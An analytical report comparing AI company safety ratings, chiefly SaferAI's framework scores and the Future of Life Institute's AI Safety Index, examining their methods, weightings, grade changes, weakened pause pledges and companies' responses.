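One possible objection to SaferAI's standard is that nobody yet knows which safety practices work for advanced AI, so a company that commits to detailed rules too early may end up following bad ones. SaferAI calls its criteria aspirational and grants that flexibility makes sense if frameworks exist mainly to help companies learn. But it argues that lawmakers in California and the EU now treat frameworks as a way to hold companies to account, and that flexible wording is badly suited to that.

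The weights are SaferAI's own judgements, and they affect the ranking. If governance counted for 15% of the total instead of 25%, with the other three dimensions sharing the rest equally, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33.0% to 32.3%. If governance didn't count at all, G42 would fall from third place to fifth. SaferAI publishes all its weights, along with more than 100,000 words explaining individual scores, so anyone who disagrees with the weights can recalculate the results.

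G42's position is also a problem because SaferAI helped write G42's framework. SaferAI discloses this beside the results, and readers can check its reasoning, but the conflict of interest remains. An adviser will naturally recommend the provisions it considers important, and SaferAI rewards those same provisions in its ratings. Including G42 also raises the peer ceiling. G42 scores 90% for having a management risk committee, while the next-best company scores 25%, and this criterion alone raises the ceiling by about one point. It is safest to leave G42 out when comparing companies, which moves Meta up to third.

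A more basic limitation for measuring investment is that none of the 65 criteria covers how much a company spends on safety. A few concern resources. SaferAI looks for details of the time and resources given to people searching for unknown risks, and for a risk executive with enough staff. But a company at the median could triple its score by copying its competitors' best paragraphs, without hiring anyone. The scores are better evidence of how precise a company's public commitments are, and they can't be converted into an amount of safety work.

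### Checking conduct against promises

In 2025 another group of researchers scored how well companies had kept their voluntary commitments to the White House. The results were uneven, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Companies did best on measures that show where content came from, such as watermarks, and worst on securing model weights. In April 2026 researchers at UC Berkeley published a separate assessment of risk management at companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*.

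The White House result is almost the reverse of what SaferAI found in the companies' frameworks. Security is one of the more precisely written parts of those frameworks, with a peer ceiling of 74%, against 40% for safeguards against misuse. Amazon, for example, devotes nearly three pages to it and names specific encryption standards. Companies may not be carrying out their security plans, or they may be carrying them out and keeping the details from potential thieves. Outsiders usually can't check how well a company protects its weights, whereas anyone with the right tool can check an image for a watermark. Companies will therefore also lose points for secrecy, even justified secrecy, in a study of conduct that relies on public evidence.

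## Grading by expert panel: the AI Safety Index

SaferAI gives credit only for what a company's framework promises. The AI Safety Index also covers what companies do, such as testing their models, publishing research and protecting whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, gathers the evidence, and a panel of outside experts grades it.

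### How FLI makes the Index

For the July 2026 edition, FLI chose nine companies, mainly those whose models ranked near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard. It also made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. It then collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous capabilities, both by the company and by outsiders.
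- Current harms (9) covers scores on safety benchmarks, user privacy, past incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4) uses the same four dimensions as SaferAI.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4) covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10) covers openness about models and risks, voluntary commitments and positions on regulation.

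Most of the evidence comes from company documents, benchmark results and news reports. FLI also sent each company a survey of 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

FLI sorts this material into grading sheets for seven reviewers from universities and non-profits. Each reviewer grades only the domains they know well and gives every company one letter per domain. The indicators have no fixed weights, so one reviewer might base a risk assessment grade mostly on outside testing and another mostly on the company's own tests. The sheets define each letter grade. For existential safety, an A requires an evidence-based strategy with quantitative safeguards, and an F means no credible strategy. These standards are absolute, so all nine companies could pass or all could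 fail.

FLI then converts the letters to numbers. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts 0.3. A company's score in a domain is the average of its reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of the six domains. Suppose three reviewers give a company a B, a C+ and a C- for risk assessment. Its score in that domain is (3.0 + 2.3 + 1.7) / 3, or 2.33. If it scores 2.0 in each of the other five domains, its overall score is 2.06.

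Only a small part of this score concerns investment. The two indicators on safety research come closest, and both are in the existential safety domain. If a reviewer weights that domain's four indicators equally, these two make up half of the domain and about 8% of the overall score.

### The four editions

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Highest overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 6 | 42 | C |
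| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | C+ |
| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | C+ |
| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | C+ |

Anthropic came first in every edition. The July 2026 edition was still the latest on the Future of Life Institute's website in early December. Its grades are below, with each company's previous score.

| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Score, Dec. 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
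|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 2.67 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 2.31 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 2.08 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 1.10 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | 1.12 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | 0.98 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 1.17 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
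| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | 1.02 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | not graded | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The text of FLI's report doesn't match its own table in two places. The text gives OpenAI a C+ overall, while the table gives it a C. The text also gives C- as the highest grade for existential safety, while the highest in the table is a D+. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is consistent with the table, because a C+ starts at 2.3 and scores aren't rounded up to the next grade.

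OpenAI scored 2.31 in December 2025, a C+, and has since lost that grade because its score fell by 0.03. If five reviewers grade a domain and one of them lowers OpenAI from a B to a B-, its score in that domain falls by 0.06 and its overall score by 0.01. Three such changes would account for the whole drop. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, but the company kept its C by 0.01. Five of the nine companies are within 0.05 of a grade boundary, so the numerical scores are a better guide than the letter grades.

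The gaps between groups of companies are much larger. Google DeepMind leads Meta by 0.69, and Meta leads Z.ai by 0.44. The reviewers said even the leaders have serious weaknesses. None of the nine companies tested its flagship model in the Index with a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on whether a model makes people better at causing harm. OpenAI disclosed that its staff were using the model widely before outside testers finished.

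Existential safety is the weakest domain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no explicit strategy for controlling AI more capable than people. They score higher than the other six companies mainly because of their research and their support for outside researchers. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told Fortune (2025) that the reviewers found it jarring that companies pursue superintelligence without such a plan. One reviewer in 2026 criticised the companies' reliance on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because detecting a problem doesn't prevent it.

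### Weakened pledges to pause

FLI's comparison of successive safety frameworks shows how each of the four leading companies weakened its promises to stop development or hold back a model:

- Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. Version 3.0, from February 2026, promises a delay only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead over competitors.
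- OpenAI first promised to release only models whose risk it rated medium or lower after safeguards. Its 2025 framework still promises to halt development at the highest threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards, but lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protection.
- Google DeepMind's first framework said that it "would" put development or deployment on hold. The second said that its response "may involve" doing so, and the versions since then contain no such commitment.
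- Meta replaced "Stop" at its critical threshold with "Develop with Mitigations" in April 2026. At the threshold below, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations".

Anthropic's reason is that strict measures taken by one company, regardless of its competitors, could be counterproductive. Tegmark has some sympathy for the people making these decisions. He told Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, that they feel trapped in a race and that only binding standards for every company can work. The panel still wants each company to keep a unilateral promise.

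In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. FLI notes that these offers hold only if well-funded competitors in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under verifiable terms. None of the offers defines what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

A company could weaken a pledge and still get a higher grade. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026, although one reviewer thought its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Meta's rose from D+ to C-. Reviewers credited Anthropic with a detailed framework and a commitment to third-party reviews, and Meta with strong analysis of how its models could lead to harm. These improvements may well deserve credit, but a reader who saw only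 the grades would think both companies had strengthened their commitments.

### Weaknesses of the method

FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't measure how much the reviewers disagree. An average of 2.0 could come from six Cs or from three As and three Fs. The published comments show at least some disagreement. Some reviewers found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank, but FLI could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming anyone.

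The panel also changes: two of the eight reviewers in December 2025 had left by July 2026, and one new reviewer had joined. If one of eight reviewers graded every company a full point higher than the others did in every domain, that reviewer's departure would lower every company's score by 0.125, about four times OpenAI's actual drop, even if no company had changed. FLI describes both the panel and the indicators as largely stable, which is fair for the last two editions. The only new indicators in 2026 cover major safety incidents and military use.

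Between those editions, the top three companies' scores fell by no more than 0.07, while scores for Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI and DeepSeek fell by 0.11 to 0.55. These four may have become less careful, or at least fallen further behind what reviewers expect. The reviewers who left may also have been more lenient than the rest toward companies that disclose little. Nobody outside FLI can tell these explanations apart without the individual grades.

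A company can also raise its grade by disclosing more. FLI acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor safety work. xAI's score fell by 0.52 in the first edition for which it didn't answer the survey, and its grade for information sharing dropped from C to D. Not answering probably contributed to the fall. But DeepSeek's score fell by 0.55, and it answered neither of the last two surveys, so a score can fall that much without a change in survey participation. Reviewers also had substantive complaints about xAI, including gaps in its tests for dangerous capabilities and reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to create sexual images of minors.

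Answering FLI's survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Another is endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. FLI lists the statement among its own projects, below Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025), the press release for the December 2025 edition. FLI therefore gives companies credit for cooperating with its research and for supporting its campaign. The survey indicator is easier to defend, because the answers contain information the public would otherwise lack.

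These two indicators have a limited effect. If every reviewer weighted the ten indicators equally, moving from the worst mark to the best on both would add 0.86 to a company's information-sharing score and 0.14 to its overall score. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, but it still got a D for information sharing. No other company's leadership signed, so the statement hardly affects the order of the rest. An extra 0.14 would still have raised OpenAI's overall grade to a C+ or Anthropic's to a B-.

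Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that FLI has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Cumming reports that one of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wants proof that the yearly risk of losing control of AI is below one in a hundred million. FLI says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. A panel less worried about these risks would probably give higher grades, especially for existential safety. The ranking might not change much, since a strict reviewer would mark down every company.

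The reliance on public evidence is harder to fix. FLI says it can't verify companies' claims and must assume that their official reports are true. It also can't assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose that information, and it may undervalue safety culture for the same reason. The reviewers' evidence on OpenAI for the 2026 edition included the company's description of how it monitors its AI agents. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring after testing it from inside the company.

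### How the companies responded

Few companies have responded to their grades in detail. After the December 2025 edition, a Google DeepMind spokesperson promised to keep improving safety and governance as its models advanced (Kachwala, 2025, *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*). OpenAI said that it invests heavily in frontier safety research and tests its models rigorously, but its quoted statement gives no figure for that investment. xAI sent what seemed to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies". The other five companies didn't respond.

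In 2026, Mistral made a more specific objection, telling Axios that FLI's approach penalises developers who publish their models' weights, because the businesses that use such models can add the safety controls they need. This is partly right. One indicator concerns whether a developer prevents others from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights. But FLI also counts open weights in a company's favour, as a form of access for outside researchers. Mistral also hadn't published a safety framework or answered the survey, neither of which is related to open weights. And xAI, whose leading models are closed, scored lower than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which publish weights.

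Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, citing participation by more than half of them, compared with very little interest at first. Participation is higher than when the Index began, but it has stopped growing. Five companies answered in each of the last two editions, with Meta replacing xAI, though the Index grew from eight companies to nine.

### Comparison with other ratings

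SaferAI rates Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. On the website AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman rated companies' efforts to avert catastrophic risks, giving Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The Index also ranks Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta.

The raters disagree mostly because they count different things. SaferAI scores only frameworks, whereas AI Lab Watch and the Index also give credit for safety research, and Google DeepMind has published far more of that than Meta. FLI lists a Google DeepMind fund that gives outside safety researchers $5 million to $15 million a year, and found no such programme at Meta.

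The grades also depend on the raters' judgement. FLI's safety frameworks domain uses SaferAI's dimensions and draws on evidence SaferAI supplied. But in December 2025 the panel gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+ in that domain, a full grade point apart, while SaferAI's study from the same month gave their frameworks almost equal scores. SaferAI applies fixed weights, whereas FLI's reviewers can decide that one missing safeguard outweighs several well-written sections.

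This shared evidence also makes agreement between the ratings less convincing. SaferAI and the Index both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but the Index uses SaferAI's material for one of its six domains. AI Lab Watch and the Index agree about Google DeepMind and Meta, but for publications up to July 2025, FLI took its list of safety papers from AI Lab Watch and added only the companies it didn't cover. If Stein-Perlman had overlooked ten Meta papers, both of Meta's ratings could have been too low. Because the panel does its own grading, the agreement shows that different people read similar evidence in similar ways, but it is much weaker evidence that the information is complete or correct.
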